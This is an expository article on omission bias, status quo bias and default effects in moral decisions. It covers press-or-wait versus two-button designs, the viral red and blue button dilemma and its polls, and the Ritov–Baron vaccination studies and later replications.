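# Two buttons, or one button and the choice to do nothing: how the default option changes life-and-death decisions

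## What "doing nothing" means in an experiment

In research on life-and-death decisions, an experimenter usually describes a danger, offers two options and records which one the participant chooses. Either both options require a response, or one of them happens if the participant does nothing. Psychologists and economists have studied the effect of that difference since the 1980s, mostly by giving people written stories. The same difference arises in experiments with animals, whose response may be a lever press, and with language models (the systems behind chatbots), whose response is text.

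In a *two-button format*, participants must press a button to choose either outcome. In a *press-or-wait format*, they press a button to choose one outcome, and the other, called the *default option*, takes effect if they do nothing.

In a hypothetical experiment, a train is heading toward a person on the track. In the press-or-wait version, the participant has one button, which diverts the train onto an empty siding. If ten seconds pass without a press, the train continues and the person dies. In the two-button version, the buttons are labeled "Divert" and "Maintain Route", and the scenario pauses until the participant presses one. Both versions have the same two possible outcomes, so anyone who cares only about who lives has the same reasons to divert the train in each.

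The tasks still differ. In the first version, the person dies if the participant does nothing, whether the participant has dozed off or is content with the death. In the second, the train doesn't move until the participant presses a button, so a participant who is content with the death has to press the one labeled with that choice.

That last difference matters a good deal to onlookers. The "Maintain Route" button comes from *The omission effect in moral cognition* (DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban, 2011). In the study's control room, the train continues whether or not anyone presses the button. *Fun With Causality and Morality*, a blog post by one of the co-authors, gives the results in years of jail. People assigned about 22 years to a man who pressed the button, the same as for someone who killed by diverting a train from a harmless path. They assigned only a few years to someone who walked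 in and stood by. The researchers argue that pressing a button leaves evidence of a choice, and that accusers need evidence to get others to back them. Pressing a pointless button may also suggest that the man wanted the victim dead, which would raise the sentence for a different reason. These are also judgments of somebody else, and may not match what people do when they face the button themselves.

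### What usually comes with inaction

In an ordinary press-or-wait dilemma, waiting usually differs from pressing in six ways. The person who waits does not move. The outcome is the one that happens if they give no response. That outcome often keeps things as they are. The person feels less responsible for it, or other people hold them less responsible. Waiting takes less effort. Somebody also designed the choice, and by letting one outcome happen by itself, the designer may seem to recommend it. If more people wait than press, a researcher cannot tell from that alone which of the six influenced them, but can build cases that separate each from the others.

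The simplest difference between acting and doing nothing is bodily movement. But some trains have a handle that the driver must hold down to keep the brakes from coming on, so keeping things as they are takes steady muscular work, and relaxing the hand changes them. A person can also move and still count as having done nothing. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron (1992) had students answer on a keyboard and press the space bar to choose inaction. The students still leaned towards inaction, although it took a key press like any other answer. This design also removes most of the effort that inaction would save, since every student had to read the problem and respond either way.

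In one of Ritov and Baron's stories, a passenger called Sam loses his present arrangement by staying silent. He has been booked on a flight for weeks when airport staff ask whether he would object to a switch. He does not object, and the new plane crashes and injures him. Another passenger objects and keeps his original flight, and that plane crashes. Twenty students ranked how bad four such passengers would feel, with 1 for the worst. The average rank was 1.60 for the passenger who objected, 2.05 for Sam, and 3.55 for a passenger who stayed on his flight without being offered a switch. So the students expected more regret from acting to keep the present arrangement than from losing it through silence.

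Specialists disagree on how to label such a case. Ritov and Baron count the objection as an action that preserves the status quo. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, review the experiment using its investment story, in which a man objects to a change of shares. They label him inactive because he did not switch. The result is regret over action under the first label and regret over inaction under the second.

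A person can bear heavy responsibility without acting. We blame a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown, even though he did nothing. Ritov and Baron mention consistent results from their own earlier work, in which people favoured acting over not acting when they saw the decision maker as responsible for those affected.

A default need not imply a recommendation. An experimenter can toss a coin in front of the participant to decide which outcome will happen if the participant does nothing. A doctor can also make a recommendation without setting a default, by recommending an operation on a form that takes effect only if the patient ticks yes or no. Ritov and Baron tested whether their students favoured inaction merely because they were reluctant to overrule somebody's proposal. The preference was about as strong in problems that mentioned no existing arrangement to change, which counts against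 that explanation.

### Omission bias, status quo bias and the default effect

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by inaction less severely than equal harm caused by action, or to prefer causing harm through inaction. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, retell an example from earlier work by Spranca, Minsk and Baron. A tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, he recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In the other, he is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it himself, and the player says nothing. Ten of 33 participants judged the player worse in the first ending and none judged him worse in the second, so most did not think recommending the dressing was worse. The example doesn't test for a preference for the present state, because both endings lead to the same meal. It also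 has no default option whose share of choices could rise.

*Status quo bias* is the tendency to keep the present state of affairs, whether or not keeping it requires action. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) first described it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, but their definition did not separate doing nothing from maintaining a current or previous decision. They gave questionnaires to 486 students. In one problem, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses an investment. In the neutral version, the inheritance is cash. In the other versions, much of it is already in one of the listed investments, and the student decides whether to leave it there. When the list had four options, 32% chose municipal bonds in the neutral version, compared with 47% when the money was already in those bonds and 21% when it was in something else. Only 19 students saw the version with the money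 already in municipal bonds.

Across all the problems, two equations summarised the pattern:

share as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share as an alternative to the status quo = 0.83 × neutral share

An option that half the students would pick on neutral terms therefore gets about 59% when it is the status quo, and the only alternative gets about 41%. Unpopular options gain the most. An option with a neutral share of 10% rises to about 25%, while one that starts at 90% gains less than two points.

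Students had to tick an option on these questionnaires even to leave things alone, so the study doesn't show what happens when an outcome follows from not responding. There is also some doubt about why students favored the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser always listed that option first, and students might have taken a portfolio inherited from a great-uncle as his advice. Most importantly, keeping the portfolio meant both preserving the present state and refraining from a change, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

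Ritov and Baron tried to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the present arrangement. Fifty students worked through nine versions of five everyday decisions, such as student loans and medical insurance. In some versions, the present arrangement would continue unless the student asked for a change. In others, it would end unless the student objected. Ritov and Baron then compared pairs of versions. When two versions differed only in which option required action, students gave conflicting answers in about a quarter of the pairs, and 72% of those conflicts favoured inaction. When they differed only in which option was the present arrangement, the conflicts split almost evenly, with 51% favouring that arrangement.

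A further experiment, with 25 students, set the two tendencies against each other. An alternative would replace the present arrangement unless the student objected. Students who had earlier preferred the present arrangement let the change happen in 27% of cases, while those who had preferred the alternative objected to the change in 10%.

Status quo bias and omission bias seem to be separate tendencies, so an experiment has to be designed to tell them apart. In the versions where both options needed an action, 62% of the conflicts favoured the present arrangement, more than chance would produce. That figure does not fit Baron and Ritov's 1994 summary that no preference for the status quo appeared when both options required action. They also report that Schweitzer found omission bias where no option was the status quo, and status quo bias where no option was an omission. The choices about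 library rules and loan terms did not involve deaths. For deaths, the cleanest test of omission bias is an equal-harm trial, in which acting and not acting do the same amount of harm.

The *default effect* is the rise in an option's share of choices when the designer makes it the default. Researchers measure it by comparing people who face the same options under different defaults. Feldman and colleagues use organ donation to show how it differs from status quo bias. Suppose someone who is not a registered donor receives a form that enrols them unless they decline. Following the default means leaving the present state. If more people become donors under this form, that is a default effect in the opposite direction to status quo bias.

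It would not establish omission bias either, because a person who never opened the envelope is counted the same way as one who read the form and felt uneasy about declining. The first is a *non-deliberating responder*, someone whose response does not depend on the meaning of the options. Infants and untrained animals are too. The share of such responders can decide the result when not responding leads to one of the outcomes. This is one reason the format matters in the red and blue button question, a thought experiment about a mass vote that may kill some of the voters.

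Published work uses the word "default" more loosely than this. In *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, the default in a choice between two items depends on what the chooser already preferred. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* concerns a car that will hit a pedestrian unless it changes course, yet it considers whether people see the passenger's death as the "default state". A reader therefore has to check whether anything would have happened without a response.

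### Forced choices, timeouts and refusals

In a *forced choice*, the participant must select one of the listed options. Ritov and Baron recommend a similar remedy for bias, which is to require a decision either way. The two-button format is an attempt to do this, but a participant can still press neither button. The experimenter has to decide what happens in that case and tell participants beforehand.

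Suppose the participant in the train story presses neither "Divert" nor "Maintain Route". If the experimenter then counts the person on the track as dead, the design has a default option, and the "Maintain Route" button is redundant. If the experimenter discards the answer, the participant has avoided the question, and the remaining data come only from people who were willing to press a button. If nobody told the participant which rule applied, her silence is hard to interpret, because she may have expected the train to wait or meant to let it run. The choice is forced only when silence has a stated consequence other than one of the two outcomes, such as having to answer the question again. A random draw between the outcomes treats the options evenly, but it lets a participant leave the decision, and perhaps the blame, to chance.

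A financial penalty for doing nothing does not reliably get people to choose. In *The Omission Strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) gave one participant 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of another's dollar. If the time ran out, the first participant received 85 cents, the owner received nothing, and 15 cents disappeared. Both were therefore worse off than if the first participant had taken 90 cents. Everyone had read the rule about the timer and passed a quiz on the instructions, yet 28% let the time run out. The share was 51% when a third person could punish the first participant by deducting up to 30 cents.

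Waiting reduced the average punishment from about 21 cents, which third persons deducted for openly taking 90 cents, to about 14 cents for a timeout. In a separate follow-up, participants could get the same 85-cent result only by selecting it. Only 6% did so without the threat of punishment and 15% with it, and third persons punished this choice more heavily than taking the 90 cents. Some of the original 28% may have timed out because they were slow, since the exact amounts appeared only when the clock started. Slowness explains the rise to 51% less well, because the clock was the same in both conditions.

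With a language model, the equivalent of the timeout is a *refusal*, a reply that selects none of the options offered. If the prompt specifies that the train runs on unless the model picks "Divert", a refusal has the same result as waiting, and a researcher can fairly score it as inaction. Otherwise, scoring it as inaction adds a default option that wasn't in the prompt. Leaving refusals out also has a drawback, because the reported percentages then cover only the replies that selected an option.

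## The red and blue button question and its do-nothing versions

In the red and blue button question, everyone in the world privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than 50% of people press blue, nobody dies. If less than 50% do, the people who pressed red survive and everyone else dies. Respondents say which button they would press.

Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, posted this version on X in April 2026, and Pirate Wires (2026) reprinted his wording. He wrote that everyone "has to" vote, which makes it a two-button question, but he gave no rule for people who press neither button. Read literally, his wording means that they die if blue falls short, because then "only people who pressed the red button survive". Abstaining also makes it harder for blue to win, because blue needs more than half of all people, not just of the votes. Under the literal rule, then, abstaining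 is never better than pressing either button and is sometimes worse than both, though a commenter on frontpage, a site for reading the Hacker News forum, thought the right answer was to press neither.

### From pills to buttons

An earlier version of the question used pills instead of buttons and spread on Twitter in August 2023. If more than half of the respondents chose the blue pill, everyone lived; otherwise, those who chose blue died. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* (2023), a discussion thread on the forum The Motte, one member reported that 65% had chosen blue while the poll was still running. He also mentioned a poll on another site that was 90 to 10 for red. If both polls had the same wording, the gap must come from who answered and how seriously they took the question.

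Urban made the button version famous but was not the first to discuss it. People on the Straight Dope message board were arguing about buttons by December 2025, in a thread called *Red button or blue button dilemma*. Urban's poll stood at 57.9% blue and 42.1% red when a member of The Motte copied the figures into *Friday Fun Thread for May 1, 2026* (2026). Another member suspected that Urban had influenced the vote by replying to his own post, partway through, that blue voters were "hanging on by a thread". This member recalled that blue was only just ahead at the time. Such a reply could well move votes, since people who want to save the blue pressers have the most reason to join them when the count is close.

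According to Pirate Wires, the YouTuber MrBeast asked his audience and got nearly the same result. Neither poll had anything at stake. Aella, a well-known Twitter user, tried to add stakes on Glosso, a small social media site she runs. She had a random 10% of its users choose, and blue voters would be permanently banned if too few people chose blue. That is a real penalty, though far less serious than death. Pirate Wires reports the same outcome again, without figures.

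YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) is the best evidence on how ordinary people answer, because YouGov chose its respondents to represent a population. From 1 to 5 May 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,112 adult US citizens. A random half read the question with red and blue buttons, and the other half read the same text with purple in place of red and yellow in place of blue.

| Answer | Red and blue (562 people) | Purple and yellow (550 people) |
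|---|---|---|
| The button that saves everyone if most people press it | 64% (blue) | 62% (yellow) |
| The button that always saves the person pressing it | 19% (red) | 24% (purple) |
| Not sure | 17% | 14% |

YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.9 points for the whole sample. For each half it would be around 5.5 points, so the differences between the columns could easily be chance. That counts against a popular suspicion that people in the earlier polls confused the colours with American political parties. One member of the 2023 thread bet that this explained nearly all of the blue vote. The results by party don't clearly support him either. In YouGov's sample, 49% of Republicans chose blue in one half and 63% chose yellow in the other, which fits his idea, but independents moved just as far in the other direction, from 66% to 52%. Each of these groups had only about 150 to 200 people.

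YouGov's comparison tests the colours, not the default, because respondents in both halves had to imagine pressing a button to get either result. The unsure answers still allow a rough guess about the effect of a default. If waiting counted as red and all 17% of respondents who were unsure waited, blue would still win with 64%. On these figures, blue would lose a press-or-wait version only if the format also changed the minds of many people who had chosen blue.

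*We Carried Out the Red/Blue Button Experiment with Life or Death Stakes* is a joke about an experiment with real deaths. It reports that 512 of 1,000 mice chose blue, and its author admits at the end that he made it up.

### The case for red and the case for blue

What a person's own vote does depends on how the others have voted.

| Other people's votes | Result of pressing red | Result of pressing blue |
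|---|---|---|
| Blue has a majority already | Everyone lives | Everyone lives |
| Blue is exactly one vote short | The voter lives, the blue pressers die | Everyone lives |
| Blue is further short | The voter lives, the blue pressers die | The voter dies with the other blue pressers |

For someone who cares only about their own survival, red *weakly dominates* blue, meaning it never turns out worse for them and sometimes turns out better. Kreuder (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Pressing the Button*, a philosopher's column on the dilemma, using a smaller grid that covers only a blue majority and a blue minority. Leaving out the case where one vote decides makes no difference to a selfish voter, but that case matters a great deal to an altruist.

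In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Everyone pressing red is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to blue would die. Everyone pressing blue is one too, because anyone who switched to red would have survived anyway. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and both outcomes meet this definition because everyone lives either way. Open Forum's *Them or us?* (2026), reprinted from The Conversation, links red with the Nash equilibrium and blue with the Pareto-optimal outcome, but both terms apply to both outcomes.

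Everyone pressing red is a more stable outcome than everyone pressing blue. If a few people press blue by accident while everyone else presses red, those few die, and nobody else has a selfish reason to switch. If people start to doubt that blue will win, every blue presser has a selfish reason to switch, and each switch makes a blue win less likely. But blue needs only a bare majority to save everyone, while red must be unanimous. Several people in *Friday Fun Thread* gave this as their main reason for pressing blue, because they doubted that any large population would agree on anything unanimously.

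The altruist's case for blue depends on the chance of casting the deciding vote. Suppose there are N other voters, and N is an even number. Let D be the chance that exactly half of them press blue, and L the chance that fewer than half do. Pressing blue saves N/2 people with probability D, and it costs the voter their own life with probability L. Someone who values a stranger's life at v times their own should press blue if

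D × N/2 × v > L

A voter who has no idea how ten other people will choose might treat every number of blue votes among them, from zero to ten, as equally likely. The voter's own blue vote saves five people if exactly five others press blue, but the voter dies if four or fewer do. Pressing blue therefore has a one in eleven chance of saving five people and a five in eleven chance of killing the voter. For someone who values everyone equally, the expected gain and loss are equal.

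The same balance holds when the whole world votes. A member of The Motte estimated that a voter who presses blue with no idea how the world leans has about a 1/2 chance of dying and saves 1/2 of a life on average. He leaned towards blue in that case because losing half of humanity would also do terrible damage to the survivors.

Most people have some idea how others would vote, and their expectations make a large difference. Suppose a voter thinks blue's share could be anywhere from 45% to 75%, with every value equally likely. With 8 billion other voters, the chance of a tie is about one in 2.4 billion. Breaking the tie would save 4 billion people, so pressing blue saves about 1.7 lives on average. It also gives the voter a one in six chance of dying, which works out to an average of ten strangers saved for each death of the voter.

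If the share of people voting blue is expected to fall between 25% and 55%, a blue vote still saves about 1.7 lives on average, but the voter's chance of dying rises to five in six. That means only two strangers are saved for every blue voter's death. If the expected range is 10% to 40%, a tie is practically impossible, and a blue voter would die without saving anyone.

The size of the population cancels out in the calculation, because a larger electorate makes a tie rarer but raises the number of people the deciding vote would save. This weakens a common argument on each side, both of which Kreuder discusses. Red pressers often say that one vote among billions cannot matter, and blue pressers often say that billions of lives are at stake. Open Forum lists worry about a particular relative among the reasons people might give for pressing blue, but this worry adds almost nothing to the case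 for blue, because the chance of saving that one person is about one in 2.4 billion.

Some blue pressers argue that they are effectively choosing for everyone who reasons as they do, so their choice counts for far more than one vote. A member of The Motte replied that such a bloc can also raise blue's share to 49%, nearly the worst possible result. Each extra blue vote adds a death until blue reaches a majority, after which nobody dies. A campaign that raised blue from 20% to 40% would therefore double the deaths.

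The calculation also doesn't settle how much people owe to strangers. Kreuder starts with the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who must save a child drowning in a pond, even if it ruins his shoes. Blue pressers can say that morality sometimes demands a sacrifice, and that pressing red shows too little concern for others. But a pair of shoes is a much smaller sacrifice than a life. Red pressers can say that risking one's life for strangers is admirable but not a duty, and is reckless when the risk is large and the chance of helping is tiny.

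People who press red can also point to those who depend on them. A commenter on frontpage describes a single parent who somehow knows that her five-year-old has pressed red. The child is safe, so by pressing blue she would only risk leaving the child an orphan. Most people also put themselves first in ordinary life. A poster in *Red button or blue button dilemma* remarked that he keeps his warm house on freezing nights when homeless people could die outside, and he counts that as pressing red.

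### Versions in which red means doing nothing

Several people have rewritten the question so that a person can stay safe by doing nothing. In 2023, a Twitter user called Roko posted the best-known version, which involves a blender big enough to kill a person. In 2026, commenters on frontpage suggested versions involving a gun and a ship.

| Version | The blue choice | The red choice | Why a large blue vote is safe |
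|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | Walk into it | Do nothing | The blender overloads and stops working |
| Gun | Fire it at oneself | Put it down and walk away | All the guns jam |
| Ship | Go aboard for a minute | Stay ashore | The weight keeps the ship from capsizing |

These versions are popular with red pressers because they make blue look absurd. The member of The Motte who quoted the blender version called it equivalent to the pill question and thought only a very stupid person would walk in. The payoffs match, apart from small differences at exactly 50%.

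The blender version changes more than the default. A blender is more frightening than a blue button, and walking into one looks like suicide. The blender version also starts with the danger, while Urban's version starts with the good news that everyone survives if most people press blue.

Two other rewrites make red look sensible but still require an action for either choice. Pirate Wires keeps both buttons but says that nothing happens to a person who presses red, while a person who presses blue dies unless more than half of the others also press blue. In a version from *Culture War Roundup*, the survivors of a plane crash can put on their life vests or turn them into a raft that works only if more than half join in. If either version lowered the blue vote, the wording or the story would be responsible, not the default.

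No result from the 2023 blender poll has turned up. The same thread reports a 90 to 10 vote for red, but that vote was on the pill question. No study has turned up that randomly assigned people to the buttons or to a do-nothing version. Far fewer people would plausibly enter the blender than press blue, but this is still a prediction. Ritov and Baron's students leaned towards inaction in everyday decisions, which also suggests more red choices in a do-nothing version, but not how many more.

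A researcher could test the effect of the default by randomly assigning people to one of three rules, while keeping the buttons and as much of the wording as possible the same. The first group would press red or blue. The second would press blue or wait, with waiting counted as red. The third would press red or wait, with waiting counted as blue. If people prefer waiting for its own sake, blue should get fewer votes in the second group than in the first, and more in the third. If they simply want to be safe, they should press red in the third group as readily as they wait in the second.

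### People and dogs who respond without deliberating

The default could change the result even if it had no effect on anyone who thought about the question. A commenter on frontpage illustrated this with a thought experiment about dogs. In the gun version, almost no dog would manage to shoot itself, so nearly all of them would end up with the red choice. If each dog were instead kept in a room until it hit one of two buttons, about half would hit red. The dogs understand neither version, so the difference comes entirely from the format.

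Some people would be in the same position as the dogs. According to Pirate Wires, Urban confirmed that even toddlers would have to choose without help. Like adults too confused or distracted to understand the question, they would respond without deliberating.

Suppose that 1,000 people vote, blue needs 501 votes, and 100 people respond without understanding the options. With two buttons, about 50 of the 100 press blue by chance, so blue needs 451 votes from the other 900. If people can either press blue or wait, and waiting counts as red, perhaps only 2 of the 100 press blue, so blue needs 499 votes from the other 900. If they can instead press red or wait, and waiting counts as blue, blue would get 98 accidental votes if 2 of the 100 pressed red.

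| Rule | Accidental blue votes | Blue votes needed from the other 900 | Deaths if all 900 choose red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red or blue | 50 | 451 (50.1%) | 50 |
| Press blue or wait | 2 | 499 (55.4%) | 2 |
| Press red or wait | 98 | 403 (44.8%) | 98 |

Now suppose that the same 468 of the 900 people who understand the question (52%) choose blue in both formats. With two buttons, accidental votes bring the blue total to 518 and everyone lives. If people can either press blue or wait, the total is only 470, and all 470 die.

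The table supports neither side, because the press-blue-or-wait rule makes it harder for blue to win but also leaves fewer people in need of rescue. If the 900 could agree on red, 2 people would die instead of 50. A voter who presses blue mainly to save toddlers has much less reason to do so when most toddlers are already safe.

Accidental blue votes can also lead to deliberate ones. A member of The Motte gave an example from his own family. His sister thinks her husband is colour-blind, so she might choose blue in case he picks it by mistake. Her husband might foresee this and choose blue for her sake, and her mother would then choose blue to save her daughter. Suppose that each accidental blue presser in the vote of 1,000 has four relatives who press blue out of loyalty. With two buttons, the accidental and loyal votes for blue total 250, and blue needs 36% of the remaining 700 people.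 If people can press blue or wait, these votes total 10, and blue needs 55% of the remaining 892.

All these numbers depend on the assumption that a person who doesn't understand the buttons is equally likely to press either. Another commenter on frontpage pointed out that animals might prefer one of the colours, and toddlers might too, or they might hit whichever button is closer. If 70 of the 100 pressed red for such a reason, blue would need 52.3% of the others even with two buttons. An experimenter could deal with this by randomizing the colours and positions of the buttons for each person.

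Some people object that a puzzle like this is meant for rational adults and that including toddlers is a distraction. Without the 100 responders who don't deliberate, blue needs 451 of the remaining 900 votes under any of the rules, so the default can change the result only by changing what those 900 people choose.

### Whether the versions pose the same problem

People who call the versions "the same problem" are right about the payoffs. If the same number of other people choose blue, pressing blue and walking into the blender have the same consequences. A person who cares only about staying alive doesn't need to consider how the versions differ, since red is safe in all of them no matter what anyone else does.

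An altruist also has to estimate how many other people will choose blue. Rewording the question can change that estimate because everyone else reads the new version too. As one commenter on frontpage put it, "A logical reframing is not equivalent". An altruist who expects between 45% and 75% of people to press the blue button can hope to save ten strangers for every time she would die. If she expects between 10% and 40% to enter the blender, going in would kill her and almost certainly save nobody, so she can consistently press blue and stay out of the blender.

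The wording can affect votes even when the payoffs are the same. Toddlers don't work through payoffs, and they would end up on different sides in the two versions. Even perfectly rational adults would have to choose between two equilibria in which everyone lives, and would need some way to guess which one the others were aiming for. A description that everyone has read can help with that, because "don't walk into the blender" is a much more obvious thing to agree on than "press red". There would be no reason to expect different votes if everyone ignored the wording and knew that everyone else did too.

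None of this shows that blue is the right answer to the button question. Much of the case for blue rests on polls in which pressing blue carries no risk. *Culture War Roundup* quotes a reply to the 2023 poll predicting that red would win if voters believed they might die. If blue's share in a real vote were around 35%, and voters had good reason to expect that, an altruist would do best to choose red in both versions. YouGov's 64% is some evidence that people would expect a blue majority, but it cannot show how many would press blue with their lives at stake.

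The versions may also differ in how blameworthy people find the red choice. One commenter on frontpage wrote that pressing red almost certainly means contributing to homicide. The commenter who proposed the ship could not see how people who stay ashore are complicit in the deaths of those who board knowing the risk. The consequences are the same, but staying ashore is an omission and pressing red is an action. If people feel less guilty about staying ashore, more of them will stay, and anyone who foresees this has less reason to board.

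## Vaccination and other written cases of harm by action or inaction

If people feel less guilty about staying ashore than about pressing red, they are showing a form of omission bias. The best-known story about this bias concerns a vaccine that protects children from a deadly disease but sometimes kills a child. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, modelled it on the whooping cough vaccine of the time. By the estimate they cite, that vaccine caused a serious neurological injury in one in 310,000 doses, far less harm than the disease had done. In 1987, its only American manufacturer was still setting aside 70% of the price to cover legal claims.

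### The vaccination problem

In the first experiment, 53 students read about a disease that kills 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents every case, but its side effects kill some children, who are not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students saw a table of vaccine risks from 0 to 9 deaths per 10,000 and the net number of lives saved at each level. They gave the highest risk at which they thought the government should make vaccination compulsory.

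Someone who wants as few deaths as possible should answer 9, because the programme would still save one child in 10,000. Only 9% of the students went that high. Another 57% gave a figure from 1 to 8, and 23% would accept no vaccine deaths, even if the vaccine prevented ten deaths for each one it caused.

Compulsion does not fully explain the students' reluctance, although some objected to it and their low answers may not reflect omission bias. In a second version with the same compulsion, the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. Given this change, 47% accepted the maximum risk and 68% accepted a higher risk than they had before, even though the number of lives saved at each level was the same. Raising the price from $2 to $10 per child made almost no difference, so expense does not explain the reluctance either.

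In another experiment, 28 students decided whether to vaccinate their own imaginary one-year-old and whether to support a law requiring vaccination. They knew that 10 in 10,000 children would die without the vaccine, and they ticked every death rate among vaccinated children that they would accept. Ritov and Baron dropped four students who had misunderstood the task. The table shows the highest death rate that the other 24 would accept, on average, in deaths per 10,000.

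| What the students read about the vaccine | Own child | Law for all children |
|---|---|---|
| Its side effects can kill | 5.46 | 5.75 |
| Its side effects can kill only 1% of children, and no available test identifies them | 4.35 | 4.63 |
| The same, with the explanation that a chemical in the body puts the 1% at risk | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| It has no side effects but sometimes fails, and the child dies of flu | 7.13 | 6.83 |

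The average student would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 children in 10,000, although the flu kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children. Mentioning a group vulnerable to the vaccine made students more reluctant, even though it did not change the overall risk and parents could not use the information. Mentioning a group vulnerable to the flu had no clear effect. Ritov and Baron suggest that people hold off acting when they notice that information is missing, which is sensible only when they can get the information.

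The last row gives a rough idea of how much of the reluctance is about killing. Even when the vaccine could fail but not kill, the average answer was about 7, below the 9 that would minimise deaths. Because 9 is close to the top of the scale, confusion or distrust of the numbers will mostly pull the average down. If the failure version is the baseline, a vaccine that can itself kill lowers the average for one's own child by about 1.7, roughly half of the gap between 5.46 and 9.

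Not vaccinating is the default in the story, but the students had to answer on paper either way, so nobody could refuse the vaccine just by not replying.

### The tennis player and the witness

In the tennis story, John wants to harm his opponent. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) first gave the story to 57 students, who compared several endings. In two of them, John recommends the dressing with cayenne pepper, either before his opponent has chosen or after the opponent has picked a different one. In another, the opponent orders it himself and John says nothing. The students rated John's immorality from 0 to −100, and 65% rated his silence as less bad than either recommendation, while one student rated it as worse than both.

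The students also read about a woman who sees a traffic accident and wants to protect the guilty driver, whom she knows. She either lies to the police or says nothing and lets them decide. Here 68% rated her silence as less bad than the lie, and nobody rated it worse. Among students who rated the two options differently in either story, the average difference was about 28 points.

The effect was weaker, at 10 of 33 students, in the later version in which John is already about to speak. Some students in the first experiment may have doubted that a silent John would have gone as far as speaking. But Spranca and colleagues also changed the question and left out the result of the match, and those changes could have contributed to the difference.

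Another of their stories is closer to the button dilemmas. A mechanic alone in a switching station sees a runaway train rolling towards some workmen, and he can send it down a second track where other men are working. Thirty-two students gave usable rankings of his behaviour. When three men ended up at risk, 21 students thought it worse to switch the train towards them than to leave it on its way, and none thought the opposite. When two men ended up at risk, 10 students ranked switching above leaving the train alone, and 9 ranked it below. So a majority judged action more harshly than inaction only when it put the larger group at risk. Just two of the 32 preferred leaving three men in danger to switching the train towards two.

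Spranca and colleagues found the same in a medical decision. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and the treatment had a 15% chance of causing it. Forty-eight students rated both options from the viewpoint of a doctor, a patient and a public health official. They preferred doing nothing, the riskier option, in 13% of comparisons. When the researchers swapped the two risks, students preferred the treatment, which was now riskier, in 2%.

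That 13% is hard to reconcile with the vaccination problem, where the average student wanted the risk cut by nearly half. The treatment cut the risk by only a quarter, yet few students turned it down.

### Whether the answer depends on the question

In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) objected mainly to how omission bias had been measured. They found no convincing evidence that a general omission bias plays an important part in vaccination decisions. According to *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020), one of Connolly and Reb's complaints was that the vaccination problem makes people balance one probability against another, when a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be easier to understand. Connolly and Reb also ran two follow-up studies in which people explained their choices, and few mentioned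 action or inaction.

Whether someone counts as biased can depend on the question. *Omission bias* briefly describes the effect and tests it with a single question about a flu that kills 10% of people and a vaccine that kills 5%. A woman who accepts vaccines with up to 60% of the disease's risk would accept this one, which has half the flu's risk, and show no bias. In Ritov and Baron's table, she would stop at 6 instead of 9 and count as biased.

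Another complaint is that participants saw the action and the inaction side by side, which may have prompted them to look for a difference. According to Jamison and colleagues, Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 that a contrast between the two kinds of design would be interesting if it was real, but they doubted that omission bias would disappear when people were aware of it. They and their co-workers also defended side-by-side endings because they make clear that the person's intention is the same in each. That defence is fair for the tennis story, but it doesn't address the complaint about balancing probabilities.

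There is little evidence from actual parents. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues posted a questionnaire to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had refused it for their children or said they would. Jamison and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that the laboratory result extends to real decisions. But readers of such a magazine are hardly typical parents, and those who had refused the vaccine may have adopted the omission-bias reasoning afterwards to defend their choice.

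### The replication and the size of the effect

Jamison and colleagues repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans recruited online. They preregistered the study, putting their predictions and analysis on record before collecting the data. Each participant read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare John's silence with his recommendation.

Participants still judged acting as more immoral than keeping quiet. When the plan worked and John won, they rated his immorality at an average of 78 out of 100 if he had recommended the dressing and 64 if he had kept quiet. When the police fined the innocent driver, participants gave the witness an average of 80 for lying and 73 for silence. When the police fined the guilty driver, the averages were 75 for lying and 57 for silence.

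Separate endings have the drawback that Baron and Ritov had in mind. Participants thought the silent witness was less intent on harm than the lying one. When the innocent driver was fined, they rated the witness's intention at 3.9 on a seven-point scale if she stayed silent and 4.8 if she lied. Anyone who believes the silent witness meant less harm has a good reason to blame her less, whatever they think about omissions. The tennis story is better evidence because the gap in intention was smaller.

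Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average was g = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The statistic g expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

g = (average for harmful action − average for harmful inaction) ÷ standard deviation

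A small correction then offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the result. The standard deviation in the replication was about 25 points, so 0.45 would be a gap of about 11 points on the 100-point scale.

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who rated the action gives a harsher rating than a randomly chosen person who rated the inaction about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 54% and 71%. A difference of 0.45 is moderate, with a great deal of overlap between the two sets of ratings, and does not mean that 45% of people prefer inaction.

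The effect was stronger when people judged morality or blame than when they decided what they would do, as in the button dilemmas. Tests for publication bias, journals' tendency to print positive results more readily than null ones, were mixed, but the effect remained after most corrections for it.

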